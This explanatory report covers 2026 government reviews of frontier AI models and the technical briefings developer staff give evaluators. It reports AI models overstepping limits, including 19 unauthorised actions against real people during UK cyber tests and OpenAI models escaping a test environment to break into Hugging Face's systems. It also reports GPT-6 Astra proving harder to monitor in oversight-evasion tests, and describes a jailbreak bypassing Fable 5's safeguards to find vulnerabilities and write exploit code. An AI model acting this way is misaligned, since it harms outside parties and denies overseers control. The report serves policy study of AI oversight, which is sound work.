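# Technical briefings by AI developers to government evaluators: what expert access during a model review involves

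## What a government model review is and where company staff come in

By early July 2026 OpenAI had sent technical experts to Washington, where they stayed to answer questions while the US government tested the company's GPT-5.6 model, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

In a government model review, scientists who work for a state examine an AI model, usually before the public can use it. These evaluators test whether the model can do things that might cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a chemical weapon. They also test its safeguards, the measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help. Some safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block harmful exchanges. The developer, the company that trained the model, knows what went into it and how it behaved in the developer's own tests. Evaluators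 begin without most of that knowledge, and company staff can supply some of it.

### Who tests models for governments

In the United States the work falls mainly to a small centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The centre began as the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up after a 2023 executive order on AI. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The newest name was in use by 12 October, when it appeared in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

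The centre's testing task has stayed largely the same while its name has changed. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, which announced the 2025 change, gave it the task of making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists the same task, with "SI" in place of "AI". Lutnick also made the centre industry's main point of contact in the government for testing, so a developer's engineers would normally meet its staff first. The centre has few staff. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart has, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

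That counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which the British government founded in 2023. It describes test suites for cyber-attacks, chemical and biological misuse, the abilities of autonomous agents, safeguards and effects on society, and says it has tested models from companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It too depends on voluntary access, and lately also on the US government's cooperation. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) recounts Politico's reporting that in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model. By October the institute was testing "the latest generation of models", the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in The Indian Express' *UK given access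 to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. He named Google's Gemini 4 Argon but gave no full list, so it is unclear whether Mythos 5.1 was included.

In the European Union, the European Commission's AI Office does this job. It supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act and has legal powers, whereas the American and British bodies rely on agreements.

### From two agreements to five

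The American arrangement began on 29 August 2024, when the AI Safety Institute announced memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI that provided for access to each company's major new models before and after public release. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* also mentions joint research on measuring and reducing risks, and a plan to work with the British institute to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements. Such feedback is hard to give without talking to the engineers who would act on it, though the announcement doesn't mention meetings or staff.

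A year later, CAISI and UK AISI had looked for security problems in the two companies' systems, and both companies had published accounts of improvements they made as a result, according to NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025). The notice is only a few paragraphs long and does not describe how the testers passed their findings to the companies' engineers.

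On 5 May 2026, NIST announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, bringing the number of companies to five. The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued under updated memoranda, a spokesperson said in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Experts from other agencies could take part and regularly gave feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. The agreements also allowed testing in classified settings.

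In its May announcement, NIST wrote that developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, so that evaluators can measure what the models are able to do without them. Company staff matter here because these versions differ from the product customers will use, and the developer's engineers know exactly how. The differences can have consequences outside the laboratory. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported that UK AISI switched off key cyber classifiers and gave models internet access during cybersecurity tests in July 2026, and that two of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

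None of this had a firm legal basis. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* noted that Congress had still not written CAISI into law when the five-company arrangement began. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* quoted a person familiar with the matter as saying that officials told CAISI to take down its May announcement soon after it went up because the White House was still working on its own order.

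### The executive order of 2 June 2026

That order, Executive Order 14409, appeared in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Most of it is about defending government computer systems. In Section 3, which deals with new models, President Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities and to design a voluntary framework for developers.

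The classified benchmarks set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials. Agencies may share the assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company could learn how its model scored but is not entitled to that information.

Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered, give the government access to a covered model, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will get it early. The order provides for government access for up to 30 days before the date the developer plans to release the model to other trusted partners. The terms of access protect confidentiality and intellectual property and guard against leaks and theft by insiders. News accounts, including Axios', usually describe the period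 as 30 days before public release, which may come well after the release to trusted partners.

The section ends by stating that nothing in it authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Officials can therefore ask for a model and for changes to its launch, but they cannot use this order to forbid the launch.

Section 3 of the order provides for access to models but not to the people who built them, so a developer that sends engineers does so under some other understanding or because it wants to. The order also does not name CAISI. Axios took this as a sign of the centre's uncertain position, although the Commerce Secretary has a consulting role through the director of NIST, the centre's parent body. Within about a month, CAISI was nonetheless the body testing GPT-5.6.

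### What is known of the August framework

A White House official told Axios that the agencies had finished the framework on time (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). On 4 August, White House staff went through it with a group of companies that, according to Nolan, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Three sources told Axios that the administration had no plans to publish it (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*), and it was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The account below therefore relies on unnamed people who attended the meetings or heard about them.

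A second Axios *Scoop* describes the framework most fully. The framework covers only closed models (those whose developers keep the underlying files to themselves) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. Neither the capabilities nor the risks are clearly defined. During the 30-day review, the models would be kept in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who opens them, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, with no single office in charge. The officials encouraged companies to hand over models as close as possible to the version they plan to release.

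The line about employees is ambiguous. Nolan cautiously read it as requiring the company's own staff to stop or reduce their use of the model while the government examined it. Under that reading, the rule could hinder expert access. If an evaluator saw a strange result on day ten and asked the developer's engineers about it, the engineers would normally try to reproduce it on their own copy. Without one, they would have to answer from memory and earlier records, unless the framework made an exception for staff supporting the review. No one has reported such an exception. The limit may instead apply only to the copy in the secure environment, in which case it would barely affect the company's own work.

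The preference for nearly finished models means that staff can describe the safeguards customers will encounter, and their answers are less likely to go out of date before launch. But if a review finds a problem a few weeks before the planned release, the developer has little time to fix it.

### The model, the documents, the people and the internal systems

A developer can give government evaluators at least four kinds of access, and the strength of the evidence that the US government receives them varies widely from one kind to another.

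| What the developer supplies | What evaluators can do with it | Evidence from US government reviews |
|---|---|---|
| The model, sometimes in a reduced-safeguard version | Run their own tests and see what it does | NIST confirms both |
| Documents, such as the developer's own test results or a description of the safeguards | Learn what the company has already measured, and plan tests around it | NIST mentions "information-sharing" but lists no documents |
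| People who built, tested or safeguarded the model | Ask questions that nobody foresaw when writing the documents | One unnamed source in Axios, on GPT-5.6 |
| Internal systems, such as logs, code and training records | Check a claim at its origin | None in the NIST announcements or the June order |

Tests, documents, company staff and access to internal systems each have weaknesses that another source can partly cover. A test shows what a model did, but an engineer can often tell whether a failure came from a real limit of the model or a badly chosen setting. A document is fixed and quotable, but its writers chose what to include. Staff can respond to a surprising result the same afternoon, but they may be mistaken or guarded in their employer's interest. An evaluator with access to internal systems could check what staff said. There is less evidence about this access than about any other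 part of American government reviews, so it is unclear how much of what experts tell CAISI its scientists can confirm.

### What counts as a technical briefing

A technical briefing is a meeting or ongoing channel in which a developer's technical staff explain a model to evaluators and answer their questions during a review. This gives the evaluators expert access, which is the ability to question the people who built, tested or safeguarded the model. An exchange counts as a technical briefing only if at least some of those listening are testing the model and what they hear can change how they test it or interpret a result.

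In Washington, "briefing" has a much looser meaning. There were many briefings of all kinds in April 2026, because Anthropic had just withheld its Mythos Preview model from public release over its ability to find and exploit security flaws, and OpenAI was offering a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to vetted users.

That month the two companies gave separate classified briefings to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. The briefings covered the new models and what they meant for the security of critical infrastructure, and touched on a White House memo that accused China of copying American models on an industrial scale. OpenAI said it had also briefed the White House and several other House and Senate committees that week. Company staff may well have explained the models in technical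 detail, but congressional staff write laws and oversee agencies, and they were not there to measure the models. Classifying the briefings doesn't change this, because it only limits who may hear the information.

OpenAI also demonstrated GPT-5.4-Cyber to about 50 government cyber defenders at an event in Washington. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* identified two of the speakers, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer and its head of national security policy. Most of the audience did day-to-day security work. Government applicants for the model went through the same vetting as commercial customers. In a product demonstration like this one, the company naturally picks tasks that go well, while an evaluator looks for tasks that go badly.

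Negotiation over a model's release is different from a review. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic, which had shared Mythos Preview with 50 organisations, planned to add another 70. *US to evaluate upcoming models* reports that the White House opposed the plan, citing national security and doubts about whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government. An engineer could explain the technical matter of computing capacity, but in that setting both sides would hear the explanation as an argument for or against the company's plan.

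### When one meeting does several jobs

A single meeting can both inform officials about a model and recruit their government as a customer. In April, OpenAI briefed the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, as part of a round of briefings on what its cyber model could do. Axios reported that the Five Eyes briefings were also meant to get the allied governments vetted and signed up to use the model.

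The June order makes such mixing likely in formal reviews as well, because it puts three decisions into one framework: whether a model counts as covered, what access the government gets, and which partners receive the model early. For example, an engineer's answer about how reliably a model can break into a well-defended network helps an evaluator interpret a test, but it may also help determine whether the framework covers the model and who may have it first. An engineer who answers candidly is therefore also giving information that bears on the company's commercial interests, perhaps without having been told so.

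The agencies have overlapping roles too. In April the NSA was trying out Mythos Preview while Anthropic and OpenAI were working out which agencies would get their new models. Two months later Trump gave the NSA's director the authority to decide which models are covered. Anthropic staff who help the NSA with the model could be supporting a user, informing the official who will decide whether their next model is covered, or both.

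In June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6, according to a source cited in Axios's *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI released the model widely after CAISI did more testing and the company met again with officials. Axios reported that OpenAI's technical experts were in Washington during the tests, but did not report whether they also attended the meetings about the release.

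## Two American reviews in the summer of 2026

Anthropic's researchers went to Washington before OpenAI's did. In mid-June 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company shut both off worldwide. Its technical staff then worked with officials for more than two weeks to restore access. OpenAI's experts went to Washington to answer questions about a model that was not yet available to the public.

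### Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before the shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June. They share one underlying model, as Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity.

Government testers already knew Fable 5's safeguards well. In the weeks before launch, the US government, UK AISI, several private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total looking for jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities at once. Anthropic did not break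 the hours down by tester or say whether its engineers sat with the government's scientists during the work.

Accounts differ on whether the government then approved the launch. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to Anthropic who said that it did. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that administration officials accused the company of failing to honour the executive order that President Trump had signed a week before the launch. The voluntary framework under that order did not exist yet, so neither side could cite a written standard that Fable 5 had met or missed.

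### The directive of 12 June

On Thursday, 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to warn him that users could jailbreak Anthropic's new models. Amazon researchers had found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit one of them.

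Officials called Anthropic the next day. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* gives two very different accounts of the calls. One source familiar with them said that the company dismissed the government's concerns. A source close to Anthropic said that officials gave no details on the first call and only asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

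The directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 that afternoon. It barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic said that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern, and that officials had so far provided only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Reuters, which saw a copy, reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned in the letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. Anthropic's engineers could not learn from the letter what had gone wrong with the safeguards.

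To respond usefully to a reported bypass, engineers need the prompts, the model's output and the tester's settings so that they can try to reproduce it. Anthropic obtained a report that day but could say only that it believed this was the basis of the directive, so its staff partly had to guess at the finding they were answering.

### The talks that followed

The person close to the company told Reuters that Anthropic's technical staff met officials nearly every day from that Friday. On Monday, 15 June, they met in person at the Commerce Department. *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026), a WIRED report, described working-group meetings there with researchers from CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director. Lutnick joined by phone from the G7 summit in France.

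The people who flew in for Anthropic included Logan Graham, who runs the team that attacks the company's models to find weaknesses, and Nicholas Carlini, a senior security researcher. Axios reported that Dave Orr, another senior technical employee, was due to attend. But Tom Brown, a co-founder and the chief compute officer, and Sarah Heck, the head of external affairs, led the discussions.

These meetings fit the definition of a technical briefing, since CAISI's researchers attended and CAISI later tested the safeguards. They were also a negotiation over whether Anthropic could sell its main product, and the company used them to repeat its public position that the administration's concerns were overblown. Graham and Carlini were well placed to explain what the bypass did, but anything they said about its severity also supported one side of the negotiation.

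### The argument over other models

Anthropic's main technical argument was that the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. It ran the tasks from Amazon's report on other models and found that many less capable ones, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the single exploit demonstration. By this reasoning, getting a result from Fable 5 adds little danger if anyone can already get it from a weaker, freely available model.

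This is a good argument about the vulnerabilities in the report, but it does not settle what else the same technique might have unlocked. Fox Business gave a much more alarming account, in which Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic said the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. The two accounts cannot both be right, and Amazon would not discuss details of its conversations with the government. CAISI could have tested the technique directly on harder targets to find out, but Anthropic's account does not mention such a test.

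Anthropic's description of the evidence also expanded. On 12 June it described a demonstration in which the model found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. It did not mention the exploit code until its post of 30 June. By then the company had spent two weeks going through the report with Amazon and the government, so the later description probably reflects a fuller review of the evidence.

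The dispute also involved the design of Fable 5's classifiers, which deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, intended to make a small failure in the classifiers let through a request from the margin before a dangerous one. Anthropic placed Amazon's bypass in that margin. An evaluator who sees a normally blocked request succeed cannot tell from the output alone whether the company had blocked it as dangerous or only as a precaution. Someone who set the threshold can explain which it was, and the evaluator can then check the explanation by trying requests that are plainly harmful.

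### How the controls ended

Anthropic thought the behaviour Amazon had described was harmless, but still trained a new classifier to detect and block it, "working closely with the government". When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes the request to the weaker Opus 4.8 and notifies the user.

Anthropic reported that the new classifier stops the technique in over 99% of cases, but did not say how many attempts that figure was based on. The figure covers only one technique, so it is little evidence of resistance to jailbreaks in general. The company also admitted that the classifier more often blocks innocent requests during routine coding.

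According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards, and its researchers agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic's summary of the government's results includes no scores or description of the tests. If the summary is accurate, it is awkward for the government, because CAISI's praise included the safeguards that were in place when the Commerce Department acted.

The government lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, so officials were evidently relying on the choice of users to limit the risk. The government ended the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5, which anyone could use, the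 next day.

Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that he was lifting the ban because the company had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", according to the Financial Times, as cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). In a public post quoted in ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*, he said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". He did not mention the new classifier in either statement or say which test result, if any, persuaded him.

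### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic made four commitments to the government in the same post that announced the end of the controls. Under the first, which most directly concerns expert access, the company will give designated government partners early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also "will dedicate Anthropic technical staff to work alongside government evaluators" during testing.

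This commitment goes further than the June order, which covers only access to models, but it is still only a public promise. Anthropic did not say how many people it would send, which teams they would come from, whether evaluators could ask for someone by name, or what staff could decline to answer. It described the four commitments as a mixture of existing work and new proposals but did not say which were which, so the practice may already have been under way.

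Anthropic also promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and to share the safeguards it builds in response, so that officials can test them independently. This would have been useful in June, when the warning went from Amazon to the government and then to Anthropic. The remaining commitments are to conduct joint research, for which Anthropic offered dedicated teams and computing power, and to work with other companies on a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

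The company also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Most of the June dispute was about the first of these. An agreed scale would have given Anthropic's engineers and CAISI's scientists the same thing to measure, though it would not have made them agree on the score.

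### GPT-5.6 from preview to release

While Anthropic was negotiating, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6. It had been working with the administration on the model since before Fable 5 went offline, a source told Axios, and had shown the White House what it could do. On 24 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it.

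The same day, Altman told employees that the company would start with a limited preview at the government's request, according to The Information. In a memo on Thursday, he wrote that the government would approve access "customer by customer". He hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later. Axios' source said the government made the request because of the model's "Mythos-like" abilities.

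OpenAI announced the preview on 26 June, the day the government partly cleared Mythos 5. It covered three models, of which Sol was the most capable. Only a limited number of government-approved organisations could use them, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI did not name the organisations in its announcement. Some versions of the models had relaxed safeguards.

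OpenAI accepted the arrangement but objected to it in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). It wrote that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders. The post described the government's role in milder terms than Altman's memo did, referring to partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". According to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026), the company said that it shared names and the government gave feedback.

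CAISI tested the model, and by Tuesday, 7 July, a source had told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. The same source described OpenAI's experts in Washington. Cyprus Mail (2026) also reported the approval, the tests and the meetings, but it credited Axios, so its report is not independent confirmation.

A White House official objected to the term "green light". "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, adding that the timing and scope of a release were entirely up to the company. That is correct under the June order, but it is hard to reconcile with Altman's memo or with Lutnick's wish for every relevant agency to approve the model first. OpenAI could legally have released GPT-5.6 without permission, but it waited after watching the Commerce Department take a competitor's product off the market.

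### Altman's account of the exchange

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. That day Altman described the review on CNBC, in remarks that Mint quoted. He said government testers would "test and find things". OpenAI would then either agree that something was a problem and say how it would address it, or reply that "this is actually, we think, a good behavior to have". He called this a "collaborative back and forth" and said that OpenAI had made "many changes" in the process. He also found the government's technical ability impressive.

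This is a first-hand, on-the-record account from the head of the company, and it describes an exchange over findings. Only the unnamed source said that OpenAI's experts were in Washington. Together, the two accounts suggest that the experts helped to interpret the findings and perhaps to decide on the fixes, but Altman did not say who conducted the exchange for OpenAI. Engineers at the company's offices in California may have handled part of it.

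A tester could see a fault in behaviour that the developer considers a feature. OpenAI wanted GPT-5.6 to help with code review and vulnerability research, because defenders need both. A tester who got the model to find a software flaw might record a safeguard failure, while the company might say that the model was working as intended. The developer's explanation can then correct a misreading or lead an evaluator to drop a sound finding.

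Altman gave no examples of either kind, and Smillie (2026) noted in *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S* that he did not detail what OpenAI had changed. The company's own documents do not identify the changes either. In the introduction to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on the day of the release, OpenAI reported that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. It also described new classifiers that monitor a model's internal activity while it writes an answer. It did not attribute either improvement to CAISI's tests. Both could have come from OpenAI's own work, since the company used more than 700,000 hours of computing time for automated attacks against its safeguards and had people continue testing during the preview.

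Several basic facts about the expert access itself are also missing from the public record:

- how many experts OpenAI sent, what they had worked on and how long they stayed
- what CAISI's scientists asked them, and whether they answered everything
- whether they saw CAISI's results in full or only the findings that officials chose to raise
- which behaviours OpenAI defended, and how often the evaluators accepted its argument
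- which changes OpenAI made, and whether CAISI tested the model again afterwards.

Without the last two, it is impossible to say how well the exchange worked. "Many changes" could mean a substantial repair or a long list of small adjustments.

### What the briefings can explain

GPT-5.6 went from a limited preview to a general release in 13 days, while Fable 5 was on the market for three days and then under export controls for 18. OpenAI's experts were available before the wide release and Anthropic's arrived after the government had acted, but the evidence that this timing explains the different outcomes is weak.

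Government testers had worked on Fable 5's safeguards for weeks before Anthropic launched the model, but that did not prevent the directive. The cases differ in the report from Amazon, which reached the Treasury two days after the launch, when Fable 5 was already in public use. No one has reported a similar warning about GPT-5.6 during its review. If one had arrived the week after OpenAI's release, we cannot know whether officials would have called the company's engineers first or sent a letter.

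The timing of OpenAI's release does not show that its experts made a difference either. When Altman wrote to employees on 25 June, he was already hoping for a wait of a couple of weeks, and it took almost exactly that long. The experts may have kept the review on schedule by answering questions quickly, but it could equally have stayed on schedule without them.

OpenAI also had advantages unrelated to technical explanation. It agreed to a limited release before anyone ordered one, so officials had less reason to use a harsher tool. Anthropic entered June on bad terms with the administration. It had fought with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, although a White House official told Axios that this quarrel was unrelated. A couple of weeks before the directive, the administration had threatened Anthropic with export controls because a foreign firm with alleged ties to the Chinese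 Communist Party had access to Mythos. Anthropic's side said it withdrew the firm's access without needing a threat. One source familiar with the administration's thinking said the company and the government spoke "different languages". Sending better engineers to the briefings would not necessarily have improved the relationship.

The order of events also gave officials and OpenAI reasons to do things differently, whether or not anyone sent experts to Washington. Officials handled GPT-5.6 after two weeks of intensive work on Fable 5, and OpenAI had seen what a refusal, or what looked like one, could lead to.

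The changes to the products are a better argument for the briefings. Anthropic went through the evidence with Amazon and the government, then built its classifier for one specific behaviour, and CAISI tested the result. That is difficult to do through letters between executives and cabinet secretaries. The engineers could probably have built the classifier from Amazon's report alone, but the talks gave them a chance to find out what officials would accept as a fix, and CAISI a chance to check it.

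The fix is also poor evidence that the government's finding was right. Anthropic kept saying that the bypass exposed only routine defensive work, and it changed the product while both of its best models were off the market. A company in that position has good reason to fix something it does not believe is broken. OpenAI was under less pressure, but it too was waiting to launch, which is a reason for caution about Altman's description of the changes as the result of collaboration.

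A more modest argument for having experts available early is that a mistake on either side does less harm when evaluators raise a problem before the wide release. If CAISI misreads a safeguard, an engineer can explain it before any customer loses a service, and if CAISI is right, the developer can repair the fault before most users could exploit it. In June, Anthropic's staff had to explain the safety margin after the shutdown, when officials had already taken the public position that the bypass was dangerous.

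### GPT-6 Astra in September

OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, went through a review after the government had finished its August framework. On 7 August, the company said it could not rule out "critical" cyber abilities in the model and was expanding its safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). "Critical" is the top level on OpenAI's own risk scale and describes a model that can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

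The release was already late. In July OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI paused new training for two weeks to strengthen its internal safeguards, then took extra time over the launch.

Altman confirmed the government's review in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). He said it was voluntary, "but we of course did it", and called it productive, as he had in July. OpenAI released Astra the next day, 3 September, first to a limited set of organisations. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters there was nothing the government "came back saying you need to change". This remark should be treated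 with some care, because The Next Web is a technology news site and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), which covered a press briefing Brockman gave that day, does not include it.

If the quotation is accurate, the result contrasts sharply with the "many changes" of July. OpenAI may have done more of the work beforehand. In a post on its preparations, OpenAI said it had invested further in training Astra itself to refuse harmful cyber requests, on top of the classifiers it had improved for GPT-5.6. Both versions it launched also blocked the most advanced cyber abilities. Experience from the first review would have helped the company anticipate what CAISI would look for, and Altman had predicted in July that the next review would go more smoothly.

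Brockman's wording is also consistent with less flattering explanations. The June order gave officials no power to tell OpenAI that it *needed* to change anything. They may have made suggestions that the company could decline, or raised concerns and dropped them after hearing its explanation. Neither Axios nor The Next Web reported whether OpenAI sent experts to Washington this time, so Astra's review is not evidence for or against the usefulness of such experts.

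The review may also have been narrow, because the government's process grew out of an order about cyber capabilities. OpenAI acknowledged at the launch that Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and it called the decline serious. Evaluators who kept to cyber capabilities could have found nothing to change in Astra's cyber safeguards without asking OpenAI's researchers why the model had become harder to monitor.

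## Agreeing who attends and what they must answer

No American law would have required OpenAI's researchers to tell CAISI why GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor. In the United States and Britain, a developer's staff answer evaluators' questions because their employer has agreed to it. In the European Union, officials can demand information and fine a company that withholds it, but they have no express power to question its engineers. In all three places, the developer and the evaluators have much to settle before the first technical briefing, starting with what happens when someone declines to answer.

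### Answers by agreement

NIST did not mention a duty to send staff or answer evaluators' questions when it announced the first agreements with developers in 2024, or in its May 2026 announcement. The unpublished August framework may contain such a duty. But Axios, reporting on the completed framework, expected the access rules to cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and non-disclosure, which mostly protect the developer. UK AISI can ask a company's engineers to talk but cannot require them to.

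A voluntary agreement can still require the company to answer questions. Under the loosest terms, the staff in the room decide how to reply to each question, and they may speak more freely because no answer or refusal can breach the agreement. The strictest terms oblige the company to answer every question within an agreed scope. Evaluators can then cite the agreement if the company doesn't answer, but the company will probably want a lawyer to check each reply, so a question an engineer could have answered in a minute may take a week.

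A more practical rule is that staff either answer a question or give a reason for declining, which the evaluators write down. This is a small burden on the company, and it shows the evaluators what they have not been told. For instance, if a developer will not discuss the data it used to train a classifier, the evaluators know to test that classifier on a wider range of requests.

Declining to take part is harder than the word "voluntary" suggests. Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*, a legal commentary on the June order, warns that participation may prove "closer to de facto mandatory" because a company that stays out risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. In June, officials accused Anthropic of dismissing their concerns and then restricted its models, which would make most companies hesitate to refuse a meeting.

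### The European Union's powers, step by step

The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), published shortly before then, explains that these powers form a sequence.

Before it sends a formal request, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer, which the AI Act calls the provider. The Act does not specify who should attend or require the developer to take part.

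Next, the European Commission may use *Article 91* to request the documents that the Act requires developers to keep, and any other information it needs to judge whether the company is complying. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline and the possible fines. People legally authorised to represent the company must answer. A lawyer may do so for them, but the company remains fully responsible if the answer is incomplete, incorrect or misleading.

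The AI Office can then test the model itself, after consulting the board of member states' representatives. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows an evaluation if the information already gathered is not enough to judge compliance, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk from the most capable models. A warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts can prompt a systemic risk investigation. The Commission may appoint outside experts to test the model and may demand access to it, including its source code.

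Before it asks for access, the office may hold another structured dialogue, this time to learn about the company's internal tests, its safeguards and its other measures against systemic risk. This dialogue is the Act's closest equivalent to a technical briefing. If engineers attend, officials can find out which tests are worth running and which documents to ask for.

If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission may ask the company to reduce the risk. It may also ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Before making a request, the Commission may hold a further dialogue with the company. The European Commission's *Article 93* lets it make binding any commitments the company offers there to reduce a systemic risk. An engineer's suggested fix could therefore become a legal obligation once the company formally offers it, which is a good reason to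 have someone present who knows whether the fix will work.

*Article 101* lets the European Commission fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph put 3% at more than €9 billion. The Commission may impose a fine for ignoring a request for information, supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, or denying access to a model, even if the company was only negligent. Christoph gave a lower ceiling of 1% or €7.5 million for refusing information or access, but the Act has only the higher one.

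### Access to everything except the engineers

The European Commission's rules for these evaluations, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, date from 20 July 2026 and entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The Commission may ask for access to the model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine its behaviour), its source code and the infrastructure that runs it. It may also ask to inspect and change the system's state while using it. Its access can include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". It can also require the company to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do.

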